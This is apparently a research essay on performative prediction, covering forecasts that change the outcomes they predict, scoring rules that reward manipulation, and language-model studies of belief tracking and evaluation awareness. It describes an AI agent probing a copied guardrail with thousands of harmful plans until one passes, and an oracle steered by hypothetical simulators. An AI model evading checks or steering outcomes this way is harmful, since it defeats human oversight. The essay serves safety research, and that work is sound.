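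In the launch-date example, forecasts of 77% and 90% are both stable. But the outcome is less uncertain after a forecast of 90%, so a predictor that makes that forecast scores better. On the usual logarithmic measure, its average loss is 0.47 bits per Friday, against 0.78 bits for a forecast of 77%. If the company retrains a predictor that forecasts 77%, the forecast won't change, because the record shows approvals on 77% of Fridays. But if the company tries ten predictors for a year each and keeps the one with the lowest loss, it will keep one that forecasts 90%. It will then have selected a predictor for making the engineer easier to predict, although it asked only for accuracy.

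Optimizing the score can make a predictor report something other than its true beliefs. A *proper scoring rule* is a score that a forecaster maximizes, on average, by reporting its true beliefs, provided the report can't affect the event. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that when the report can affect the event, such rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that matches the event's probability once the forecast is made), unless it is an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

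For example, suppose that f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, so each ten points on the forecast add two points to the engineer's real chance of approving. The only honest forecast is 70%. Under the quadratic score, which penalises the squared error, a forecast of about 77% does better, even though she would then approve only 71% of the time. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate but also makes the outcome a little more certain, and the second effect is larger. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast missed the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. These are toy cases with a simple linear reaction, so the size of the error is weak evidence about real forecasts.

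A better scoring rule can make this dishonesty arbitrarily small for yes-or-no questions, though not for questions with three or more outcomes. But it still doesn't make the predictor indifferent between fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest. In the bank example, if the scoring rule treats "run" and "no run" alike, forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, and both score better than 60%. The score gives the predictor no reason to favour 10%, the forecast under which the bank probably survives, over 90%.

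The remedy they describe is to hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, then observe new outcomes and repeat. This leads to honest forecasts, and which fixed point training reaches depends on where it started. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely on the same principle. They rule out any training signal based on a forecast's effects after people use it, including choosing among trained versions by their later accuracy. Much of a language model's training already has this property, because the model guesses words that someone has already written and its guess can't change them.

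Removing the incentive doesn't prevent the harm. If retraining for the bank forecast starts at 65%, the forecast rises to 90%, and if it starts at 55%, the forecast falls to 10%. An arbitrary starting value can therefore ruin the bank, even though nothing selected the forecast for that effect. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable predictions settle on the worst possible ones, when the predictions' own effects are taken into account. The forecasting record might not reveal a problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

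A system can also have a goal without an incentive to have one. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could accidentally produce an optimizer hidden in a predictor's weights, but argue that this would be rare. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a practical check, which is to tell a model that people will try to do whatever it says, and then ask it about something complicated that they will do in the future.

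### Whether the image of an agent is an agent

*Weeping Agents* treats all these cases as the same thing. It defines agents as mechanisms by which the future influences the past, though the author accepted a reader's correction that only possible futures can do this. For example, the engineer imagines next week's outage and delays the release today. A predictor that truthfully reports her decision is also an agent by this definition, whether people use the report to help her, to thwart her or for something unrelated. A designer who wanted a predictor that isn't an agent would have to remove every trace of agents from its data, which is impossible or self-defeating for a powerful system, according to the essay.

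The definition is too broad because it counts a newspaper that prints the moves of a chess game as an agent. The moves result from two players' long search through possible futures, and a reader can learn a winning combination from them. But nothing selected the printed moves for their effects on readers. The newspaper would print the same moves if they bored every reader or if half the readers misused them.

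We can therefore test whether a predictor steers or only carries information about optimized actions by changing how people will react to its output, keeping the facts about the event the same, and seeing whether the output changes. In the example of the engineer who would like a launch date, suppose the managers reverse their policy without the engineer's knowledge and now announce a date only if the forecast is below 60%. The real engineer still approves 77% of the time, so an accurate forecast stays at 77%. But the faulty search now counts the announcement as a benefit of delaying. It rates delaying at 0.9 and approving at 1.0, and the forecast falls from 90% to 55%, which again gets the managers to announce a date. The forecast changes with the managers' policy, as an agent's actions would.

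The test is harder to apply when the forecast affects the event. If an announcement changes what the engineer does, a new policy also changes the facts, and an honest forecast has to change with them. We then have to ask how the predictor arrived at one correct answer rather than another. *Weeping Agents* has a stronger argument here. It argues that a world with agents in it tends to have several fixed points, so designers need either a guarantee that all of them are acceptable or a principled way to avoid the bad ones. This applies to the bank and to Alice and Bob, and it doesn't require calling the predictor an agent. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction as the test, between predicting agents honestly and being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes.

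Ruthenis challenged the essay with a more extreme case, a computer that runs an agent but has no output. It could even run the agent in encrypted form, so that the computation looks like noise to anyone without the key. Ruthenis concluded that a good enough world model could likewise contain agents without behaving like one towards its operators.

The essay's author called this a disagreement about words. People would still call an ordinary agent program an agent if someone cut off its outputs, because it would act if it ran somewhere that mattered. A better point is that nobody builds a computer they can't use. The sealed computer shows that containing the image of an agent isn't enough to make something act like one, but it does so by having no output, and a predictor must have one.

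Ruthenis added a small display. The agent inside has to produce proofs of work, results that are hard to find but easy to check. A verified program checks each result and shows it only if it is valid, and the hardware can't display anything else. People get useful work from the box, and the agent can only provide a valid result or withhold it. Withholding one may matter to someone, so the agent still has a little influence, but the box as a whole isn't much of an agent.

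The display is safe because each result is checked before anyone relies on it, and because a valid result is harmless whatever the agent hoped to achieve with it. The managers' forecasts have neither property. Nobody can verify on Thursday that an engineer is 90% likely to approve on Friday, and in the launch-date example that percentage alone led the managers to announce a date.

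## Whether abstract reasoning about an agent blocks its influence

Nobody can check the managers' forecasts before relying on them, but a designer could still try to prevent an emulated engineer from running inside the forecasting system. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis hopes to do this with a world model made of abstractions. An abstraction here is a high-level fact that captures what many low-level details have in common. For example, to predict how a political crisis will affect a friend's job, you can work out its effect on the economy, then on her company, then on her position, without having to think about any other company.

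### Going straight to the answer

In the comments, Ruthenis compares this kind of modelling with computing a sine. The sine of x equals an endless sum,

$$\sin x = x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\cdots$$

but anyone who recognises the sum can write sin(x) and reason about that function without adding up the terms. Ruthenis expects a good world model to treat nested predictions in the same way.

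Take the earlier case in which the engineer's real chance of approving is 0.56 + 0.2p after a forecast of p. A predictor could simulate an engineer who reads a forecast from a simulated predictor, which simulates another engineer, and so on. If the innermost engineer reads a forecast of zero, she approves with probability 56%. The next one out reads 56% and approves with probability 67.2%, and the next two give 69.4% and 69.9%. But a predictor that sees the pattern can solve for the end of the series at once:

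$$p = 0.56 + 0.2p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{0.56}{1-0.2}=0.70$$

Ruthenis adds that the nested version isn't even a faithful approximation, because it has to stop at an office without a working forecasting system, and the real situation contains no such office.

The shortcut exists because this engineer's response is regular. Some calculations have no known shortcut. If her decision depended on the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, the predictor would have to run the function or guess. Human decisions presumably fall somewhere in between. A few facts about her may be enough for a forecast of 77%, but on the day she finds a security hole, her decision could depend on the steps that an abstraction leaves out. One commenter on *Research Agenda* doubted that people can observe the steps in their own expert judgement, such as a scientist's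 taste in research problems. If no compact description of such judgement exists, an abstract model may predict it badly.

Where the method does work, it avoids the dangers of running an emulation, because there is no emulated engineer who could notice the missing log entries or wonder why a stranger is offering her a million dollars.

### An accurate conclusion carries the influence

A correct shortcut gives the same answer as the long calculation. So if the real engineer acts to affect forecasts about her, an accurate forecast has to reflect that, even if the predictor reaches it in one line of reasoning.

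Suppose again that she values a public launch date at 0.5, and that the managers announce one only if the forecast of approval is above 80%. Her other utilities and β are the same as before. This time she may know about the system, and she decides before hearing whether they have announced a date.

| The real engineer | Value of approving, as she sees it | Accurate forecast | Do the managers announce a date? |
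|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the forecast | 1.0 | 77% | No |
| Knows, and treats the forecast as already settled | 1.0 | 77% | No |
| Knows, and expects the forecast to match whatever she decides | 1.5 | 90% | Yes |

The engineer in the last row reasons that a good forecaster will have foreseen her decision, so there will be a launch date if she approves and none if she delays. She approves partly for that reason, so this is strategic influence. The predictor needs only three numbers to model it.

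A faulty search that used the predictor's knowledge in place of the engineer's also produced a forecast of 90%. That forecast was wrong, so training would tend to correct it. In this case the engineer really does approve 90% of the time, so training for accuracy would preserve the influence.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study what happens when one player can pay to learn what another will do. They assume that the simulated player, for example an AI system, either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it. If a subsidy makes simulating worthwhile in every case, the simulated player becomes the leader, who in effect moves first and chooses with the other's response in mind.

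One of their games fits the engineer's situation well. She can review the release fully or cut corners, and the managers can hire extra testers or not. The first number in each cell is the managers' payoff and the second is hers.

| | She reviews fully | She cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| They hire testers | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| They don't hire | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without a forecast, she does better by cutting corners whatever the managers do. They expect this and don't hire testers, so they get 2 and she gets 1. Now suppose they always learn her choice before making theirs. They will then hire testers only if she reviews. Reviewing gives her 2 and cutting corners gives her 1, so she reviews. The accurate forecast has given her control over their decision and reduced their payoff from 2 to 1. This result depends on what the managers learn, not how they learn it, so a short argument about her would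 have the same effect as an emulation.

This kind of influence can also benefit everyone. In another of their examples, Alice is deciding whether to trust a company's AI system with $100,000. Without simulation, she expects the company to cheat, so she walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system first, there is an equilibrium in which Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

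### Reasoning about each other without an endless regress

The amount of computation required may not protect an abstract predictor from the influence of an engineer who reasons about it. For her to influence it this way, the predictor has to reason about her reasoning, which includes its own reasoning, and so on. This regress is a real obstacle for simulations, since each layer has to run the next. But arguments can refer to one another without running anything, and a short result in logic called Payor's lemma shows how arguments that do so in a circle can still reach a conclusion.

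Suppose two companies run automated negotiators, and let x be the statement that both keep a deal. Write □x for "x is provable". Both programs follow the rule that they keep the deal if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. In symbols, the rule is □(□x → x) → x. It looks circular, but x follows from it:

1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
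2. Step 1 is itself provable, so if x is provable, then "□x → x" is provable.
3. By the rule, x is true whenever "□x → x" is provable. Together with step 2, this gives □x → x.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof of "□x → x", so it is provable.
5. By the rule again, x is true, and both companies keep the deal.

Neither negotiator simulates the other, and the proof doesn't get longer if the negotiators are more complicated. The lemma requires that both follow a precise rule and can prove facts about it. Nobody can prove such things about an engineer or a large neural network, so in practice a predictor would have to rely on rougher reasoning that might fail. But the lemma shows that mutual influence doesn't always require nested simulations.

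### When the agent simulates the predictor

The predictor may have less computing power than the agent. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a problem about this called "Agent Simulates Predictor", which *Example decision theory problem* presents as a case where more computing power leaves an agent worse off.

It builds on Newcomb's problem, which Bostrom (2001) describes in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that you would take only box B.

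In Drescher's version, the predictor doesn't simulate the agent. It has a general description of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent has enough power to run the predictor's whole program. Events then unfold like this:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns what the prediction is.
2. The agent now regards the contents of box B as a fixed fact. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
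3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow this reasoning in outline. It concludes that an agent of this kind will take both boxes, and it leaves box B empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that took only box B, and that the predictor expected to do so, would have got $1,000,000.

The real agent does the self-modelling by running a copy of the predictor on its own hardware. The predictor's model of the agent can be arbitrarily coarse, as long as it includes the fact that the agent can run the predictor. Leaving that fact out would only make the prediction wrong.

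This agent doesn't exert strategic influence, because it treats the prediction as fixed. Its power still changes the prediction, but in a way that leaves the agent worse off. An agent that treats the prediction as following from its choice would take only box B, because the predictor fills that box for agents that do. That agent does exert strategic influence, and here too the predictor never ran the agent.

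A formal version of the problem suggests that these two agents differ in whether they can establish that the prediction depends on their choice. The agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs about each other, one in a weaker logical system and the other in a stronger system that can prove the weaker one reliable. If the agent has the stronger system, it can prove that the predictor will fill box B exactly when the agent takes only that box, so it takes only box B and gets the million. If the predictor has the stronger system and the agent only has more time to search, the agent can work out the prediction but can't prove that it will be correct, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

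Several commenters on *Example decision theory problem* thought the problem was ill-posed. One complained that it doesn't say what happens if the predictor fails to reach a conclusion. Another argued that a predictor should respond only to what an agent does, not to the theory by which it decides. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* answers the second complaint with the case where the agent and the predictor meet many times. The predictor can then learn the agent's policy from the agent's past actions, so the agent's source code no longer matters.

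A model that learns from a record can also transmit an agent's influence even when the model is very coarse. Suppose the forecasting system reports only a single fraction, the share of past Fridays on which the engineer approved the release, which is 77 out of 100. If she knows this and wants a forecast above 80%, she can plan ahead and approve the next sixteen releases in a row, which brings the share to 93 out of 116, or 80.2%.

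### Declining to be moved

Ruthenis replies that a sophisticated reasoner need not fall for manipulation. Brute-force simulators get manipulated by the agents they run, but a reasoner that understands what those agents are doing can take it into account.

Matolcsi illustrates the more general version of the malign-prior argument with a story that casts doubt on this. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the most likely observations. During a crisis with an alien civilization, people ask it how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. By ordinary calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulations of oracles at such moments are easy to run and may greatly outnumber the real cases, so it is probably in a simulation. It thinks a civilization that wants to influence real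 oracles is likely to be running the simulation, and it estimates that most such civilizations have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. They would make the simulated president approve of surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, and real humans lose their territory as a result.

The oracle understands the simulators' scheme perfectly without ever emulating them. Because its only goal is to predict observations correctly, this understanding changes its answer.

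Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was asking for a probability when the humans cared about expected value. If there are a million simulated crises for every real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much, then the real case deserves a thousand times the weight of all the simulated ones together. An adviser that weighed its answer this way would recommend war. Asking about expected value changes the question but not the oracle's agent models. Matolcsi also admits that this probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term.

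If oracles in general ignored such schemes, nobody would have a reason to run the simulations, so ignoring them could also remove the motive for manipulation. A civilization might still run the simulations, hoping to make its threat credible. Abstraction gives a predictor an advantage here because, unlike an oracle that emulated this civilization, one that reasons only about what such civilizations generally do would never examine it in particular. The advantage weakens if many predictors elsewhere are naive, because the schemes could still work on them.

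Declining means something different for the managers. The forecasting system would be wrong if it reported 77% for an engineer who will approve 90% of the time, so only the managers can decline. They could do so by announcing a date only if she would be more than 80% likely to approve *without* any link between the forecast and the announcement. Without that link, her chance is 77%, so they announce nothing. Once she learns of this policy, approving no longer brings her a date, and her actual chance of approving also falls to 77%. To apply it, the managers need a predictor that can separate her ordinary reasons for approving from those the forecast creates. An abstract, readable model might do this better than an opaque emulation.

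### Exploits that nobody has worked out

The defender's other, stronger reply is that an abstract model contains no running mind that could discover something its designers had missed. An emulated security expert could spend a simulated week looking for a flaw in the forecasting system and might find one. An abstract model might conclude that she would probably find a flaw, without describing the flaw itself. Similarly, you can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without knowing any of the moves.

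Ruthenis points out that human world models store knowledge in pieces and combine them only when needed. Most people have never thought of a triangular lightbulb, but they can picture one as soon as someone mentions it. If the planned world model works this way, it wouldn't piece together its knowledge of a flaw in the forecasting system until it needed to for a question. Asking *whether* the expert would break in is then much safer than asking *how*, since a good answer to *how* has to include the method, even if the model finds it without emulating the expert.

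The argument also assumes that building the model hasn't produced a hidden reasoner, as a search through fast programs might. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* observed that such a reasoner couldn't outperform a prediction method that used its computing power perfectly, but that real methods are rarely so efficient. Ruthenis accepts a version of this worry. A world model powerful enough to be useful has to come from strong optimization, and *Research Agenda* treats anything produced that way as inherently dangerous, whether or not it resembles an agent.

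### What the real agent knows

Abstraction best protects a predictor from an agent's influence when the real agent has never heard of the predictor. An accurate forecast about that agent contains no attempt to influence the predictor, and an abstract model runs no copy of the agent that could develop such a plan after encountering glitches or odd questions. The remaining risks come from the predictor's side, such as a search that treats the agent as knowing what the predictor knows.

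Even a small suspicion changes this. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the managers use a forecast that will match her decision. Approving is then worth 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 to her. The accurate forecast rises from 77% to 80.2%, which is just enough for the managers to announce a date. Secrecy would therefore have to be nearly complete, which is hard to imagine for a predictor that many people consult.

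Blocking an agent's influence is harder still for a guardrail, the use that Bengio and colleagues propose, because the agents it judges may well know that guardrails exist. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and an AI agent obtains a copy of it. If the errors are independent, the agent can test 5,000 harmful plans on the copy and have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that the guardrail will pass. The agent can do this whether the guardrail represents it with three numbers or with a full emulation, because the search happens on another computer before the guardrail sees any plan.

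## What experiments on language models show

Language models are the best available test case for these arguments. They predict text by modelling the people who write it, and researchers can run them thousands of times and inspect their internal states. But they are only a partial test case, because the predictor and the character are harder to tell apart than in the office example. There, the modelled engineer is one component of the forecasting system's world model. In a language model, the same network predicts the text and produces the words of every character in it. If a character says it might be in a simulation, the remark could come from what has happened to the character or from something the network learned elsewhere.

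### Simulators and characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) sets out a *simulator account* of language models, in which the "simulator" is the network together with the procedure that picks words from its predictions, and the "simulacra" are the characters that appear when it runs. A prompt that opens with an engineer's email fits many possible writers, and each further sentence rules some of them out. The characters may behave as though they have goals, but on this account the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and it doesn't play its characters to serve a hidden purpose.

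Philosophers disagree about whether such characters have minds. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that they can count as having minds on a view like Dennett's, because it can be useful to treat them as having beliefs and desires that persist through a conversation. The experiments below require only a distinction between what a character could know and what the network has stored, so they don't depend on how this disagreement is resolved.

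The account fits best when a network has only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train the network to behave as a helpful assistant, often by rewarding it for completing tasks. This further training changes what the network does. For example, a chess network trained to imitate grandmasters reproduces their mistakes, while one trained to win learns to avoid them. *Simulators vs Agents*, a series of essays, accepts that real systems mix the properties of simulators, agents and tools. Most of the experiments in this section use assistants, which are not simply agents inside a world model.

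### How networks keep track of who believes what

Stories about false beliefs can show whether a network represents a character's view separately from the facts. In a standard example, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models and trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover both what the protagonist believed and what the all-knowing reader knew. According to the same work, such models represent the reader's view fairly stably, but their representation of the character's belief can shift when a prompt is reworded in ways that shouldn't matter.

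A probe can show that information is present without showing how the network computes or uses it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation itself, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3-70B. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The network finds out what Carla believes about her container in four steps:

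1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance, so Bob is the first character and Carla the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of Carla and her container next to the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it copies their labels to the end of the prompt, finds the place where the same labels are stored, and retrieves "second drink".
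4. It uses that label to find the word "coffee", which is the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 *lookbacks*. These steps work like pointers in a computer program, which store the address of a piece of data instead of the data itself.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran the model on a second story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. They copied the internal state at the end of that prompt into a run on the original story. The result depended on which of the network's successive layers they copied from. Copying from layers after the 56th changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the network had already looked up the word. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is not the correct answer for either story. The explanation predicts this because the network at that stage holds only the label "first drink", and the first drink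 in the original story is Bob's beer.

If the story adds that one character can see the other, the network labels that sentence too, and later uses the label to bring in information about the character being watched. The researchers found similar mechanisms in two other models, with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The network keeps a small record of who is connected with what, much like the belief variable in the engineer's goal description. It does not emulate Carla, since none of the four steps corresponds to her looking at a container, remembering what she poured or wondering what Bob is doing. A coarse model can therefore represent false beliefs and the limits of what someone has seen, at least in a very simple world.

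But the stories are only a few sentences long, and the researchers analysed only those that the model answered correctly. A harder task may need more detailed processing. If a user asks for the engineer's reasoning before her decision, the network writes about the failed tests, then the outage in March, then the payment code, and each sentence can influence the next. This is much closer to a cognitive emulation, although the steps may not match those of any real engineer. Users can therefore use the prompt to influence, to some extent, how detailed a language model's models of agents are.

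Language models can also produce nested characters. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a simulated expert who simulates a child who simulates a friend. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 160 negotiations between pairs of language models to test whether the inner layers are accurate. Each model had a private table showing how many points each of five issues was worth to it, so the researchers knew the right answer to every question about what the other side wanted.

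The negotiators identified their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They did better on a question with more nesting, correctly predicting what their partner believed about *their* top priority 72.5% of the time. This is probably because both sides had read the same conversation, so a negotiator could predict its partner's belief by judging how its own priorities came across in the conversation, without working through the partner's reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that the models track the conversation much better than they track what the partner is thinking.

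A model's own interests also distorted its picture of the partner. Each model read a finished conversation and received a private points table of its own. The models identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when their table matched the partner's, but only 51.6% of the time when it had the opposite priorities, although the evidence about the partner was identical. In effect, the models filled gaps in their knowledge of the partner with their own preferences.

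### Characters that use what only the network can see

The network's information can leak into a character in a similar way. Zhang (2026) studied this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, using 480 scenes like those in computer games. In one, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what they said. The network's input includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the character's languages, which omits Spanish, so in a correct reply the character would admit to not understanding.

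Zhang pairs each scene with another that has a different object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang takes the percentage of replies that name the scene's own object or place and subtracts the percentage that name the other scene's. If 70% of replies named the mirror or the warehouse and 3% named the other scene's object or place, the result would be 67 percentage points.

Across 11 models with publicly available weights, the leak averaged 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of the models could state the limits of the character's knowledge when asked directly, but in the foreign-speech scenes where they did so correctly, the leak was about the same (68 points). In some replies, the character claimed not to understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot. The leak also affected actions. When a character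 had to choose between two places to search, changing a fact hidden from it shifted the choice by 49 to 63 points in the four models Zhang tested this way.

This same error led the forecasting system to predict padded status notes, using the predictor's beliefs in place of the engineer's. Here trained networks make it, and most do so even though they have the correct beliefs available. Zhang's scenes involve hidden objects, not hidden facts about the predictor, so they don't show a character trying to influence anything. But they make it harder to interpret a character that talks about being simulated. If the prompt mentions a simulation, the character may repeat this without having inferred it from its own world. An earlier benchmark, *TimeChara* (2024), found a related failure in which characters know their own future, such as a fifth-year Harry Potter who mentions his wife.

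Within two families of small models, the leak grew with size. In one, it rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion, perhaps because the smallest models made less use of the hidden content. Yet five of the six commercial models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose leak fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang set it to write out more reasoning before answering. Reasoning rarely helped the other models.

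Good behaviour could also depend on trivial details. One open model, Gemma-4-31B, went from 0 to 96 points on one set of scenes when Zhang rearranged the scene descriptions. Giving the network only what the character could observe stopped it from leaking information the character couldn't have. Asking it to write the line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character made little difference. So the information the network received mattered much more than whether it was playing a character or describing one.

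### Awareness of being tested

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, is the closest thing researchers routinely measure to an agent recognising that it is simulated. A test resembles a simulated office because someone has invented the situation to see what the model will do. However, the model in a test is the whole network running normally, rather than a component of another predictor's world model.

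To find out whether a model can tell that a prompt comes from a test, researchers ask it, look for remarks about tests in its output, or train probes on its internal activity. These methods can give very different results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared remarks and probes in six models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real conversations fairly well. But on questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The probe's score for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the answer would mention a test.

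The internal signal can still affect what a model writes. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened it in some of the models, those models mentioned tests more often. Counting such mentions can therefore miss a distinction that the network represents and could use.

The rate of such remarks also varies widely between experiments. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The tests and models differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The increase at OpenAI can't have come from a larger network, because a network doesn't grow during a training run.

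#### Model size

Researchers have looked more closely at size because they can compare several versions of one model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and reported that awareness grows smoothly with size. The study left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same test prompts on a different set of models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The smooth trend disappeared:

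| Model | Probe score (0.5 is chance) | Accuracy when asked directly (50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

In the Gemma 2 family, both measures fell as the models grew. Manek's results refute a universal law, but they cover only 11 models, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

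The kind of evidence that models use may change more consistently with model size. Needham and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons models give for suspecting a test into types, including the prompt's formatting, artificial-looking content, memory of a known test, and reasoning about the prompt's purpose. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used these types to classify the reasons given by six models. Formatting and artificial content made up more than 90% of the stated reasons in models below 5 billion parameters and about 60% in those closer to 12 billion, where memory and reasoning about purpose rose to about 35%.

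A model can thus detect a test from the layout of a multiple-choice question, without any detailed reasoning about its situation. These results also show why a network's size is a poor measure of how detailed its model of people is, since a larger network may model people in more detail or may just have memorised more tests.

#### Written-out reasoning

Written-out reasoning is a better substitute because it adds intermediate steps that can affect the answer. Heidari and colleagues compared several training stages of the Olmo 3 models, including one that teaches the model to reason at length before answering. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of outputs with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the original text predictor to 3.8% in the assistant and 6.1% in the reasoning model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the shares were 0.5%, 2.5% and 3.2%, but an earlier assistant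 stage had already reached 3.7%.

Written-out reasoning may increase the number of remarks about tests, but the effect is small and uneven, and a model that writes more has more opportunities to mention a test. The internal signal was already present in the original text predictor, and its direction hardly changed between the assistant and reasoning stages. The reasoning stage seems to have changed how often the model expressed the distinction more than how it represented it.

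#### Noticing a simulation without suspecting a test

Unlike most of this work, *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that face conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, distinguishes an artificial situation from a test. It counts an agent as simulation-aware if the agent treats its environment as simulated but never treats the situation, the people or the data as built for the agent. The usual clue is a clock that moves forward only when the agent uses a tool. Like the missing entries in the engineer's build log, this clue comes from the surroundings, and simulating the clock in more detail would remove it without changing the agent.

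The network may also recognise an experiment from its instructions alone. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviewed 576 studies that used language models to simulate human societies. When six leading models were shown the studies' instructions and asked what each simulation was for, they identified the goal in 65.2% of cases. In a pilot review of fewer papers, older models identified it in 50.8%. Because the models were asked directly, these results don't show that a simulated citizen arguing about politics would draw the same conclusion, or act on it.

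### Longer descriptions of real people

Studies that simulate survey respondents vary the level of detail more directly. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them answer surveys and play economic games for real money. In a revised version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person, leaving out the answers to the questions they were testing, and asked it to answer as that person would.

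| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation with measured personality | Average error in economic games (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

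Always choosing the most common answer would have predicted 59.3% of the survey answers, so demographics alone added almost nothing. The interviews improved predictions a lot, but only for attitudes and personality. In the economic games, the simulated people were too rational, like goal descriptions whose β is too high. They leaned further than the participants towards the choices that earned the most money, and the interviews didn't correct this.

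Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values but not how they act on them when money is at stake. *The PIMMUR Principles* offers another possible explanation. Leading models recognised the purpose of classic strategic games and social dilemmas in about 84% of cases, and a model that recognises a famous game may be more likely to give the textbook answer. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

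The researchers varied the detail of the description, not of the computation, so these results don't show that a finer-grained computation improves prediction. Randomly deleting 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the interview with bullet points gave 68.7%. A conventional statistical method based on decision trees, which doesn't emulate anyone's thinking, reached 72.6%, about the same as the best simulation. It used demographics and other survey answers and, unlike the simulation, was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

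According to the researchers, the interviews help because the model sometimes finds an answer in the transcript and at other times combines the transcript with general knowledge, for instance when it infers that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Neither process requires the model to reproduce what the student thinks while filling in the survey. The study measured accuracy, so it can't show whether a richer description makes a simulated person more likely to notice the simulation.

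### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would have to vary grain, nesting depth and access to the predictor's knowledge independently. No published study appears to do this, though existing methods cover much of what it would need. It could start from a single network, so that size and earlier training stay the same, and train different versions of it to forecast the decisions of simulated engineers:

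| What varies | Settings | Closest existing work |
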